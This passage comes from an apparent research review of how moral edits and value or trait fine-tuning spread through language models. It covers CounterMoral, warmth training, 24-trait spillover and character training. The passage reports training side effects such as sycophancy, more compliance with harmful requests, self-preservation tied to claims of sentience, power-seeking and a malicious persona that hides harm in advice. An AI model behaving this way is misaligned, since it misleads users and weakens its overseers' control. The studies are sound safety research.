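ROME did somewhat better with a larger model. On the smaller set of broad actions, it scored 0.47 for reworded actions with Llama-2-7b, compared with 0.30 with GPT-2 XL. MEMIT, which extends ROME to many edits, produced nearly the same pattern when making 300 edits at once, scoring 0.26 for reworded actions and 0.80 for reworded verbs.

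### Do the results show how models store morality?

Because LoRA did better than the specialized editors, Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely across a model's weights than factual knowledge is. LoRA's better performance is weak evidence for this. The choice of subject is a simpler explanation for ROME's low score, and Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA was also competitive with ROME at editing facts. LoRA's advantage would support the suggestion only if it were larger for moral edits than for comparable factual ones, and CounterMoral doesn't compare the two.

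LoRA's advantage also varies with the judgment. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as each of nine experts would. These judgments are professional, not moral, but they involve similar trade-offs between values. AlphaEdit, the newer weight editor, matched five of the experts better than LoRA did, by less than five percentage points each. LoRA matched the other four better, one of them by more than 25 points.

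When Lin and colleagues also gave the editor the criteria that the experts said they used, its accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that some of the criteria were rationalizations, since the experts wrote them after scoring. Editing a model to follow a stated rule may therefore not give it the judgments that the rule is supposed to explain.

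### Why the neighborhood scores look so good

The neighborhood scores are all close to zero, which seems to show that moral edits hardly spread to other actions. But the score is an absolute difference in probability:

$$\left|P_{\text{after}}(\text{verdict} \mid \text{prompt}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{verdict} \mid \text{prompt})\right|$$

Suppose GPT-2 XL gives "dishonesty" a probability of 0.0004 after "Lying to a friend demonstrates". An edit that completely removed this judgment would score 0.0004, which is ROME's pooled result. The same score could mean a trivial drop from 0.9000 to 0.8996.

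Other results in the paper suggest that low starting probabilities explain much of the pattern. To check that their new verdicts were unusual, Ripa and Davies subtracted the probability of each new verdict from that of the old one. The differences were consistently close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. They conclude that the model gave the two verdicts about equal probability, but the differences would also be close to zero if it gave both almost no probability. The differences were somewhat larger for deontology and largest for utilitarianism. The neighborhood scores were also largest for utilitarianism with every method except SERAC, as expected if the scores partly reflect how likely the verdicts were before editing.

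SERAC's score of zero is easier to trust, because the original model answers any prompt that the classifier judges to be out of scope. For the other methods, the ratio of the two probabilities would be more informative than the difference. Ripa and Davies first tried the standard locality test, which checks whether the model's answer changes, but every method got the same score. They acknowledge that their locality tests are limited.

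### What the rewordings leave out

CounterMoral's rewordings are closest to the alias test in RippleEdits, so they don't test whether an edit spreads to the implications of the new verdict. For example, if a model comes to treat shoplifting as "social rebellion", the benchmark doesn't check whether it also recommends lighter punishments, admires shoplifters or helps someone plan a theft.

Some of the edited sentences are hardly moral judgments. "Stealing from a store is seen as criminal activity" describes what people think, and someone who approves of shoplifting could agree with it. One utilitarian edit replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects, and both versions are claims about the effects of conservation. CounterMoral may make facts and norms look more alike than they are, because part of what it edits is factual.

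### Can one edit change wider conduct?

In their 2025 work on behavior editing, Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether one moral edit affects a model's other moral judgments. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets. In one scenario, a student discusses who contributed what to a group project. The good action is to credit teammates, and the bad one is to exaggerate one's own part. Huang and colleagues made a single edit toward either good or bad conduct, then measured moral accuracy, the share of answers across many scenarios that matched the datasets' labels.

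Huang and colleagues found that one edit could raise or lower a model's moral accuracy well beyond the edited scenario. ROME and a form of fine-tuning generally had larger effects than an instruction in the prompt. Edits to conduct and edits to verdicts worked about equally well. However, the researchers seem to have tested each kind on separate datasets, so it is unclear whether changing a model's verdict also changes its conduct.

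General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because its other abilities barely changed. After harmful edits with ROME, Llama3-8b scored 61.8% on a test of yes-or-no questions, down from 62.2%, and its arithmetic and reasoning scores fell by less than one percentage point. The edits could still have taught the model to prefer a certain verdict word whenever a question sounded moral, which would change its moral accuracy without changing anything we would call the model's values. Moral accuracy is also a single average, so it can't show whether judgments close to the edited one moved more than distant ones.

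Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used ROME to insert one sentence with a gender stereotype into Llama3-8b, and the model's answers also became more biased about race, religion and sexual orientation. These biases don't follow logically from the inserted sentence, though a prejudiced person might hold all of them. The effects of persuasion may spread more selectively. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports that strengthening one belief in conversation also moved a related belief but left an unimportant one fairly stable.

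Huang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with CounterMoral's near-zero neighborhood scores, since both studies used ROME. The studies used different models and scenarios, but CounterMoral's measure could easily have missed the kind of changes that Huang and colleagues found.

### Looking for the moral parts of a model

A moral edit would be easier to contain if models had separate components for moral judgment. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for such components in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

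The researchers used pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". They gave a model the worse phrase followed by "is morally", replaced the output of one attention head with that head's output from a run on the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved toward words like "right" and away from words like "wrong". In each model, they selected the ten heads that stood out most on moral pairs.

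These heads could respond to morality, to judgments of any kind, or just to the word "morally". To tell these apart, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs and had them rated by five people who didn't know the intended categories. Of the 227 pairs they kept, 80 were moral and 107 involved some other norm, such as prudence ("inspecting" or "forgetting" the tent before a camping trip) or etiquette ("greeting" or "avoiding" the host of a party). The other 40 described things, such as a harvest, without judging anyone's conduct.

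The ten heads were just as important for the other norms. The ratio of their share of the total effect on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms averaged 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. With "morally" in the prompt, removing the heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others. The heads even mattered for phrases about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle.

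Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from a model's activations. The features that had seemed to be about morality mostly responded to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a real moral question, and barely active for moral questions without the word.

The models could still distinguish moral matters from others. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they favored the right kind of standard 81% to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues removed an activation direction associated with moral words from the eight smallest models. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all.

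*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent different moral concerns as distinct directions, and that adjusting these directions changes moral behavior. Liga and colleagues regard such findings as compatible with theirs, since a model can represent the kind of question it is given separately from the mechanism that produces its judgment.

This suggests that a moral edit could spread by altering the shared machinery, which would shift verdicts about rudeness and carelessness along with those about theft, however little these have in common. That might explain the broad shifts that Huang and colleagues found, but nobody has shown that their edits worked this way. ROME changes a different part of the model from the attention heads, and Liga and colleagues didn't test edited models. Researchers could check by asking a model about table manners and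 camping trips after a moral edit.

### No agreed list of consequences

Even a perfect measurement of spread would not show whether a moral edit had spread correctly. The state of the world determines much of what follows from a change of fact. For example, if Rome really became part of France, we could find out which laws applied there. But what follows from a change of norm depends on why the norm changed, and moral theories differ on the reason.

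Suppose a developer edits a model to judge that lying to spare a friend's feelings is right, where it used to judge that it was wrong. The four theories in CounterMoral could explain the new verdict in different ways:

| Theory | Why the lie might be right | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on well-being | It leaves people happier overall | Verdicts on thefts and broken promises that have similar effects |
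| Deontology, which judges acts by moral rules | The rule against lying has an exception for kindness | Verdicts on other kind lies, but not on kind thefts |
| Virtue ethics, which looks at character | A kind person would tell it | Verdicts on blunt honesty, which may now seem unkind |
| Care ethics, which stresses caring relationships | It protects a friendship | Verdicts on lies to family, but perhaps not to strangers |

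A committed utilitarian could accept the new verdict on the lie only by changing their mind about its effects, so their change of norm would begin as a change in factual belief. A deontologist could accept the verdict without learning anything new about the world. A test that requires verdicts on theft to stay the same would therefore count changes that follow from one of these theories as errors.

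The theories do agree that an act keeps its verdict when someone describes it in different but neutral words, and that the same act can't be both right and wrong overall. CounterMoral's rewordings test part of this agreement. Listing any further correct consequences requires choosing a theory, and Ripa and Davies note that there is no consensus on which one is right.

Many consequences of facts are also only probable. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered animal that turns out to be a vertebrate. This should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts might disagree. If annotators split into two camps, the average of their answers would not match either camp's view.

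To get definite answers, Hase and colleagues trained a small model on generated sentences about an artificial world, in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They also fitted a statistical model that calculated how a rational agent should revise its beliefs after each edit. When they edited the language model with a simple form of LoRA, it learned the new facts. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. In one case, it learned that a person had attended a different university but didn't change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

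Hase and colleagues could grade these answers because they had decided in advance which facts depended on which. They acknowledge that other statistical models would also have been reasonable. Someone could build a similar test for norms by choosing a moral theory and working out its verdicts, but a language model that failed the test might be following another theory.

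## Which other values change when one is trained in

Developers who want a model to be more honest or more creative usually train it on hundreds or thousands of answers that express the value, rather than editing a single sentence. Those answers can teach the model other values too. Arora and colleagues trained 15 values into eight open models, one value at a time, and looked at which other values then appeared in the models' writing. Values with similar meanings often appeared together, but training also had side effects with no obvious connection to the target value.

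### Values that appear together

Arora and colleagues' preference-training datasets ranged from 637 pairs of answers for violence to 66,509 for empathy. Human annotators found the target value in about 77% of the answers they checked, but in only 38% of those meant to show empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people hardly notice empathy in a chatbot because they expect it.

Three of the eight models were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other five had already learned to follow instructions in later training. Each model wrote answers to 6,360 requests about political issues, such as an essay on environmental sustainability, and another language model listed the values in each answer. These are the percentages of answers that expressed the target value, averaged over all 15 values, for six of the models:

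| Model | Unchanged | System prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-trained | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, instruction-trained | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-trained | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

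Training alone added less than two percentage points in each of the five instruction-trained models, while a system prompt that named the value added far more. The results for neighboring values come from models that had both the training and the prompt, so in these five models the prompt may be responsible for much of the change in those values.

Models trained to express creativity often expressed innovation as well. Justice appeared with fairness, and honesty appeared with respect and transparency. The training seems to have spread to values with similar meanings, but some of this overlap may come from the labeling. A sentence about treating everyone equally expresses both justice and fairness, so the labeling model could count one value as two.

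The lists also rank values by how often they appeared, not by how much they rose. Empathy, understanding, inclusivity and respect are near the top for targets as different as humor and engagement, so these models probably express them anyway. The instruction-trained models that were supposed to become deceptive mostly expressed transparency and accountability. Their earlier training seems to have overridden the new target.

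### Validation and refusals

Arora and colleagues also tested the models for human-like language, such as claims to have emotions or a body. Targeting any of the 15 values made the models use more empathetic language and do more to validate the user's opinions and feelings. Some effects were more specific. For example, models with the humor treatment more often claimed to have a physical body.

If the same change follows training on violence and training on empathy, it can't depend much on what the target value means. It could come from the datasets that supplied all the training pairs, from the system prompts, or from further training of any kind. Training a copy of each model on pairs not sorted by value would help to separate these causes.

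The effect on refusals did vary with the value. Given 500 harmful instructions, models refused more often after training in empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often after training in violence or deception. Training in creativity reduced refusals even more. This may be because a creative answer is almost never a refusal, so rewarding creativity also rewards compliance. That would be an example of the hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe.

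Scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, so damage to the model's general ability is unlikely to explain these effects.

### Warmth and wrong answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied a single trait, warmth, in more detail in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

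The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with users' mistakes is a form of sycophancy that nobody had openly asked for in the training data.

The warm models probably still had most of the knowledge they failed to use. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A ROME edit, by contrast, often leaves a model unable to recall other facts about the edited subject.

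Models may learn from human writing that warm people avoid contradicting others, or the training data may have taught agreement more directly. The rewriting instructions in an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) included reassurance, inclusive "we" and "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. The rewritten answers therefore expressed several traits at once, including validation, which is fairly close to agreement.

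Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect. The cold models mostly matched or beat the originals, and at worst their error rate rose by three percentage points. Telling the models to be warm in a system prompt had effects similar to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

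Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and, for each of three models of about 8 billion parameters, trained one copy on warm rewrites of the answers and another on the original answers. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama's score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set of answers. On school arithmetic, a DeepSeek model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.59 with the warm answers and to 0.55 with the original ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that training on data unlike the tests caused much of the loss that others had attributed to warmth.

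The two controls are not equivalent. Ibrahim and colleagues used larger models, and GPT-4o had rewritten the cold answers, possibly improving them. Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, so training was more likely to damage the models generally. We can also learn little about sycophancy from their results, because all three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before training.

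Warmth itself still seems to have done some harm. When Shi and colleagues trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warm answers did little harm to most scores, but a measure of honesty under pressure fell by 9 to 23 percentage points in all three models. Copies with a tone suited to each task scored higher on honesty than the warm copies in every case.

Whether training in warmth weakens refusals also depends on what else the training dialogues show. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that training on ordinary warm dialogues made some models more willing to help with harmful requests. Training on dialogues in which a warm assistant calmed a disagreeable user had the opposite effect. Both kinds of data train warmth, so the difference must come from the other behavior in the dialogues.

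### Measuring spillover among 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a much larger scale. They strengthened 24 traits one at a time, including agreeableness, narcissism, self-preservation and the tendency to claim sentience, and measured all 24 each time. They used demonstrations, reinforcement learning, system prompts and a prompt containing eight example answers. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method suited every model.

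The results for one model and one method form a matrix. Each row is a trait the researchers targeted, and each column is a trait they measured. The diagonal shows how well the method worked on its target, and the other cells show spillover to other traits.

A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait in question and scored the rest from 0 to 100 for that trait. Each trait had at least 100 test questions. The researchers replaced questions that tended to bring out several traits at once, since these would make unrelated traits appear to change together.

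To compare traits, Hunter and colleagues convert the judge's score $s$ into a logit:

$$L(s) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{s + 0.5}{101}$$

The small adjustments in $q$ keep scores of 0 and 100 from producing infinite values. They then average the logits over the test questions for trait $B$ and divide by $\sigma_B$, the spread of the logits for that trait across the original model and all the versions that the same method produced. Writing $\bar{L}_B$ for the average, $M$ for the original model and $M_A$ for the model after an intervention that targets trait $A$, the spillover is

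$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\bar{L}_B(M_A) - \bar{L}_B(M)}{\sigma_B}$$

Suppose $A$ is cooperation, $B$ is punitiveness, and every answer's punitiveness score rises from 40 to 60. A score of 40 gives $q = 40.5/101 \approx 0.401$ and a logit of about $-0.40$. A score of 60 gives $q = 60.5/101 \approx 0.599$ and a logit of about $0.40$. The logit rises by about 0.80, so if the spread for punitiveness is 2, the spillover is $0.80/2 = 0.40$.

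The logit gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 90 to 98 is a difference of about 1.52, almost twice the difference for the rise from 40 to 60. This makes sense for a trait like compliance with harmful requests, where going from almost never complying to sometimes complying is an important change. But we can't work out from a spillover score how many points the judge's score moved unless we know where it started.

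All of these scores depend on how a single judge model interprets each trait. A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 of the answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's. This agreement is reassuring, but the two models could share the same mistakes, and the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human ratings.

### How much spills over

In the median successful run, the other traits moved an average of 0.27 times as much as the target, ignoring direction. The median was similar for every method and model. At that ratio, moving the target by 2 units would move the others by about 0.54 on average. Some individual effects were very large, though. For example, training a model to express more certainty lowered its agreeableness by 2.2 units.

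Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs because the intervention failed to change even the trait it targeted. Training on demonstrations failed for five of the 24 traits in Qwen3.5-9B but for only one in its base version. Most of the failures involved kind traits, such as agreeableness and caring about animals, which post-training had probably already strengthened. Arora and colleagues also found that base models were easier to change by training.

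Hunter and colleagues then asked what would have predicted the spillover from training on demonstrations. They measured each forecast with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts the effects in the right order and 0 if it gives no information about their order:

| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training in the other two models | 0.71 |
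| A system prompt for the same trait, in the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the other traits, in the same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait, in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Training on data that targets no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
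| The effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

To predict which other values will change when one is trained in, it is more useful to know what the same training did to a different model than what a different method did to the same model. This was also true of reinforcement learning, whose spillover in one model matched its spillover in the other models (0.63) better than it matched the spillover from a system prompt in the same model (0.52). So the values that change when a developer strengthens one depend partly on the method.

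The figure of 0.71 may overstate how alike the models are. All three trained on the same 50 demonstrations for each trait, so if those demonstrations also happened to show another trait, all three models could have learned it. But each combination had only one run, and random variation between runs would make the agreement look weaker than it is.

### Effects that run one way

If spillover between two values, such as honesty and cooperation, depended only on how close they are, it would be about the same in both directions. Gradient similarity, which Qin and colleagues used to predict the spread of factual edits, is also symmetric.

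Hunter and colleagues tested this by predicting the effect of $A$ on $B$ from the effect of $B$ on $A$. For seven traits, they had also trained models toward the opposite trait, which helped when the effects were negative. The predictions were fairly good for reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.56) but poor for training on demonstrations (0.18).

Training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59, but training it to be narcissistic lowered its humility by only 0.08. Spitefulness also had mostly one-way effects. Training on spiteful answers made models more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests, but training on narcissism or power-seeking hardly made them more spiteful.

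Some of this asymmetry could come from the measurements. Some interventions moved their targets farther than others, and a trait that starts near the top or bottom of the scale has room to move in only one direction. Hunter and colleagues excluded the clearest cases of the second problem, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The asymmetry may also arise because one norm can imply another without the reverse being true. For example, spiteful people often want others punished, but many people who favor harsh punishments aren't spiteful.

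Because of this asymmetry, developers would learn little about which harmless traits might make a model power-seeking if they took the shortcut of training one model on demonstrations of power-seeking and seeing what else changed.

### Resemblance to human personality

Some traits tend to occur together in people. Narcissists, for example, are more likely than others to seek power. Hunter and colleagues matched the models' traits to similar human ones and had Claude Opus 5.5 use the known correlations between the human traits to forecast the spillover for every pair. The forecasts correlated with the measured spillover at 0.32, and at 0.41 for the pairs most strongly linked in people.

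It worked much better for some traits than others. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.71 for effects on narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence, but $-0.14$ for effects on self-preservation. That may be because a wish not to be shut down or retrained has no close human counterpart.

The researchers also looked for groups of traits without assuming that they would match human ones. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why many measurements vary together. Three dimensions accounted for about half of the variation in 19 traits:

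| Traits that tend to rise together | Traits that tend to fall as they rise |
|---|---|
| Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking, sycophancy | None of the main ones |
| Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | None of the main ones |

All three dimensions appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, while randomly shuffled data seldom passed 0.58. However, the analysis pooled every method. On their own, the successful runs that used demonstrations to train models toward a trait supported only one or two dimensions.

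The groups don't follow the everyday meanings of the words very closely. Sycophancy grouped with narcissism and power-seeking rather than with agreeableness. Cooperation grouped with honesty and rule-following, separately from caring about others. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that written descriptions of values barely predict which ones move together.

Hunter and colleagues see the resemblance to human personality as partial support for the persona selection model, which explains these side effects as changes in the character a language model plays. They add that it doesn't explain why the side effects differ between methods.

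Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, also looked for human structure in models' values. In Schwartz's theory, ten basic values form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Chen and Shen had models judge an action in each of thousands of social situations, before and after an intervention aimed at one value. They measured how strongly the changes in the ten values varied together across situations.

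The values with the strongest links to others were often next to each other on the circle, which suggests that the structure of human values plays some part. But many of the strongest links between particular pairs joined distant parts of the circle. The overall strength of the links had little to do with how far the target value moved. With example-based prompts, the change in the target ranged from $-0.18$ to $0.83$, while the measure of linkage stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. If a change to one value were causing its neighbors to change, we would expect a bigger change to strengthen those links.

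### Drift

The average effect of training the *other* traits was one of the best forecasts in Hunter and colleagues' comparison. To predict how training on cooperation will affect punitiveness, this forecast leaves out the cooperation run entirely. It takes the average change in punitiveness after training on humility, narcissism, caring about animals and so on:

$$\hat{S}(A \to B) = \text{average of } S(A' \to B) \text{ over all } A' \text{ other than } A \text{ and } B$$

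This average measures drift, the change that training causes regardless of which trait it targets. Its correlation with measured spillover was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the forecast from human psychology. So we can predict a good deal about what happens to punitiveness without knowing which trait the developer was trying to change.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the average training run raised claims of sentience by 0.72, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. These changes mostly made the model more like its base version. Across the 24 traits, they correlated at 0.88 with the differences between the base model and the assistant, or 0.72 after allowing for a general tendency of scores to move toward the middle. This is probably because new training of almost any kind partly undoes the training that turned the base model into a helpful assistant.

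Hunter and colleagues also trained copies on neutral data, with no target trait, which give a second estimate. For Qwen3.5-9B, these copies changed in the same directions but by less. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.15, for example, and caring about the user fell by 0.34.

The true size of the drift is probably between the two estimates. The average over other traits may include effects that trait demonstrations share with each other but not with neutral answers, such as taking a strong stance. Neutral data may leave out some changes that any attempt to train a trait would cause.

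In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers also found evidence of drift inside one model. They measured how training on each of 24 traits shifted the model's activations on neutral prompts. Every pair of shifts pointed at least partly in the same direction, even for supposedly opposite traits. After they removed the part the shifts shared, the shifts for supposed opposites were still no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits.

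Given these results, a value that changes along with the target value isn't necessarily close to it. A model that becomes more punitive after training on cooperation, for example, might have become just as punitive after training on something else. Factual editing has a similar problem, since the damage from Wang and colleagues' ROME edits hardly depended on distance from the edit.

Drift doesn't explain all of the spillover. Hunter and colleagues still found the three groups of traits after subtracting each method's average spillover, which removes much of the drift. A fairer test of closeness in meaning would measure how well it predicts the spillover that remains after the same subtraction.

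### Cooperation and claims of sentience

Several apparently harmless traits had worrying side effects in all three models. These are the strongest ones after training on demonstrations, averaged over the models:

| Trait in the training data | Trait that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Appetite for risk | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
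| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Cooperation is the most surprising of these. Cooperative people tend to be kind, but training on cooperation lowered both agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52. For this trait, the forecast from human psychology was misleading, since it had a correlation of $-0.44$ with the results.

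Allowing for drift changes the picture. Suppose that cooperation had the same effects in Qwen3.5-9B as it did on average over the three models. Subtracting that model's drift gives

$$\text{compliance with harmful requests: } 0.84 - 0.56 = 0.28$$

$$\text{caring about the user: } -0.52 - (-0.99) = 0.47$$

On this rough calculation, about two-thirds of the rise in harmful compliance would have happened anyway. The effect on caring changes sign, because the model would care less about users than it did before training but more than it would have after training on a typical other trait. This is much closer to what human psychology predicts. A developer who released this model would still have to deal with the full change, since users experience the drift too.

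The link between claiming sentience and self-preservation is harder to attribute to drift alone. Drift probably contributes, since harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than they raised any other worrying trait. But the next-largest effect on self-preservation, from rule-based ethics, was only about half as big. Claiming sentience therefore seems to have an additional effect, perhaps because a character who claims to have experiences has a reason to object to being switched off.

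### Traits that come with the data

The changes that remain after subtracting drift may still reflect the particular answers in the training data. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations never show one trait alone. An answer written to be cooperative may also be compliant, confident or brief, and training a model on 50 such answers doesn't specify which of these traits the developer wanted. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm answers similarly mixed warmth with validation.

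Training a model on answers that target no trait can still shift it toward the traits of the model that wrote them. In an earlier version of their tests, Hunter and colleagues had three models answer neutral questions, with no instructions about character, and trained copies of a small Llama model on the answers. Copies trained on Qwen3-8B's answers shifted strongly toward Qwen3-8B's traits, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38, no better than chance, for a Nemotron model. Training on neutral data may therefore cause some of the drift that researchers use the data to measure.

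Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the demonstrations for the 24 traits, so some of the spillover could come from that model's habits. Having several models write the cooperation demonstrations could test this. If harmful compliance rose by the same amount whichever model wrote them, the link with cooperation would be much more convincing.

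## Character training with documents and reasons

Demonstrations of one trait usually show others too, so developers who want a norm to spread in a particular way give the model more information about that norm. They describe a whole character, explain the reasons behind a rule, or train the model on documents about how it should behave. These methods can make a norm spread to situations quite unlike the training data, but the results vary a good deal with what the documents contain and what training follows.

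### Building a character

AI companies shape the personality and values of their assistants through what they call character training, but they have not published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built the first open version. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on 11 personas. Some were matters of style, such as sarcastic or poetic. Others involved values, including a loving persona, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity, and a malicious one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice. The method has three steps:

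1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten statements in the first person. For the humorous persona, one of these is about joking over its own imperfections.
2. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of requests in character. The small model answers the same requests without the constitution. Preference training then makes the small model favor the larger model's answers over its own.
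3. **Introspection.** The small model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all of these.

The introspection step is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. When the researchers asked a Llama model with the nonchalant persona for its biography, it generated a text that explained its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight invented guiding principles. Training on such texts extends the character beyond the ten original statements with details that the model generated.

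To see which traits had changed, Maiya and colleagues named two traits in a system prompt, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary request, and a judge model guessed which trait it had picked. After 25,000 rounds with about 150 traits, the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the model would pick a trait over one rated 200 points lower about 76% of the time.

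The constitutions described only the traits the researchers wanted, but the opposite traits also became less common. For example, the loving and flourishing personas both made models less inclined to choose arrogance. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution as well as its wording. Elo scores are relative, so some of the decline follows automatically from other traits' scores rising. The better evidence is that the traits that fell tended to be natural opposites of the ones in the constitution.

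The three models also became more alike. Their rankings of the 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. But all three had learned from GLM 4.5 Air's answers, and Hunter and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's traits from its answers even when the questions are neutral. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to grade models may introduce bias.

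### How deep the character goes

A persona has not spread very far if the model drops it as soon as someone asks. Maiya and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to 500 requests, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a classifier to predict the persona from each answer. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Steering vectors preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but did badly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average, and introspection made it more robust than distillation alone.

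In a harder test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." The ordinary first answer tended to pull the trained model back to its old manner. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which would be 1 if it identified every persona correctly:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
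| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

These tests resemble the challenges Slocum and colleagues used to measure how deeply models believe implanted facts. However, the classifier may have recognized a persona mainly by its tone. When the researchers asked different Llama personas where to buy steroids, every answer they show is a refusal, and only the manner differs. Sarcastic and caring refusals follow the same rule, so a persistent persona doesn't necessarily mean the model's decisions have changed.

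Changing the character changed some factual answers. With the malicious persona, Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. The drop is unsurprising because, under its constitution, that persona was meant to give plausible but misleading information. Maiya and colleagues found little change in general ability with the two kind personas, loving and flourishing. Yet Qwen's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one, although the flourishing persona was meant to favor telling hard truths. Llama's score fell less and Gemma's rose slightly, so the effect depends on the model.

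### Documents before demonstrations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which norm a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations by first training it on text about the intended norm. Midtraining comes between a model's original training on large amounts of text and its later fine-tuning as an assistant.

The developer first writes a model spec that gives the norms and the reasons for them. Another model then generates varied documents that discuss the spec. The developer trains the base model on these documents as if they were ordinary text, then fine-tunes it on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. The documents are meant to teach the model what the norms are and why they make sense, and the conversations to teach it to act on them.

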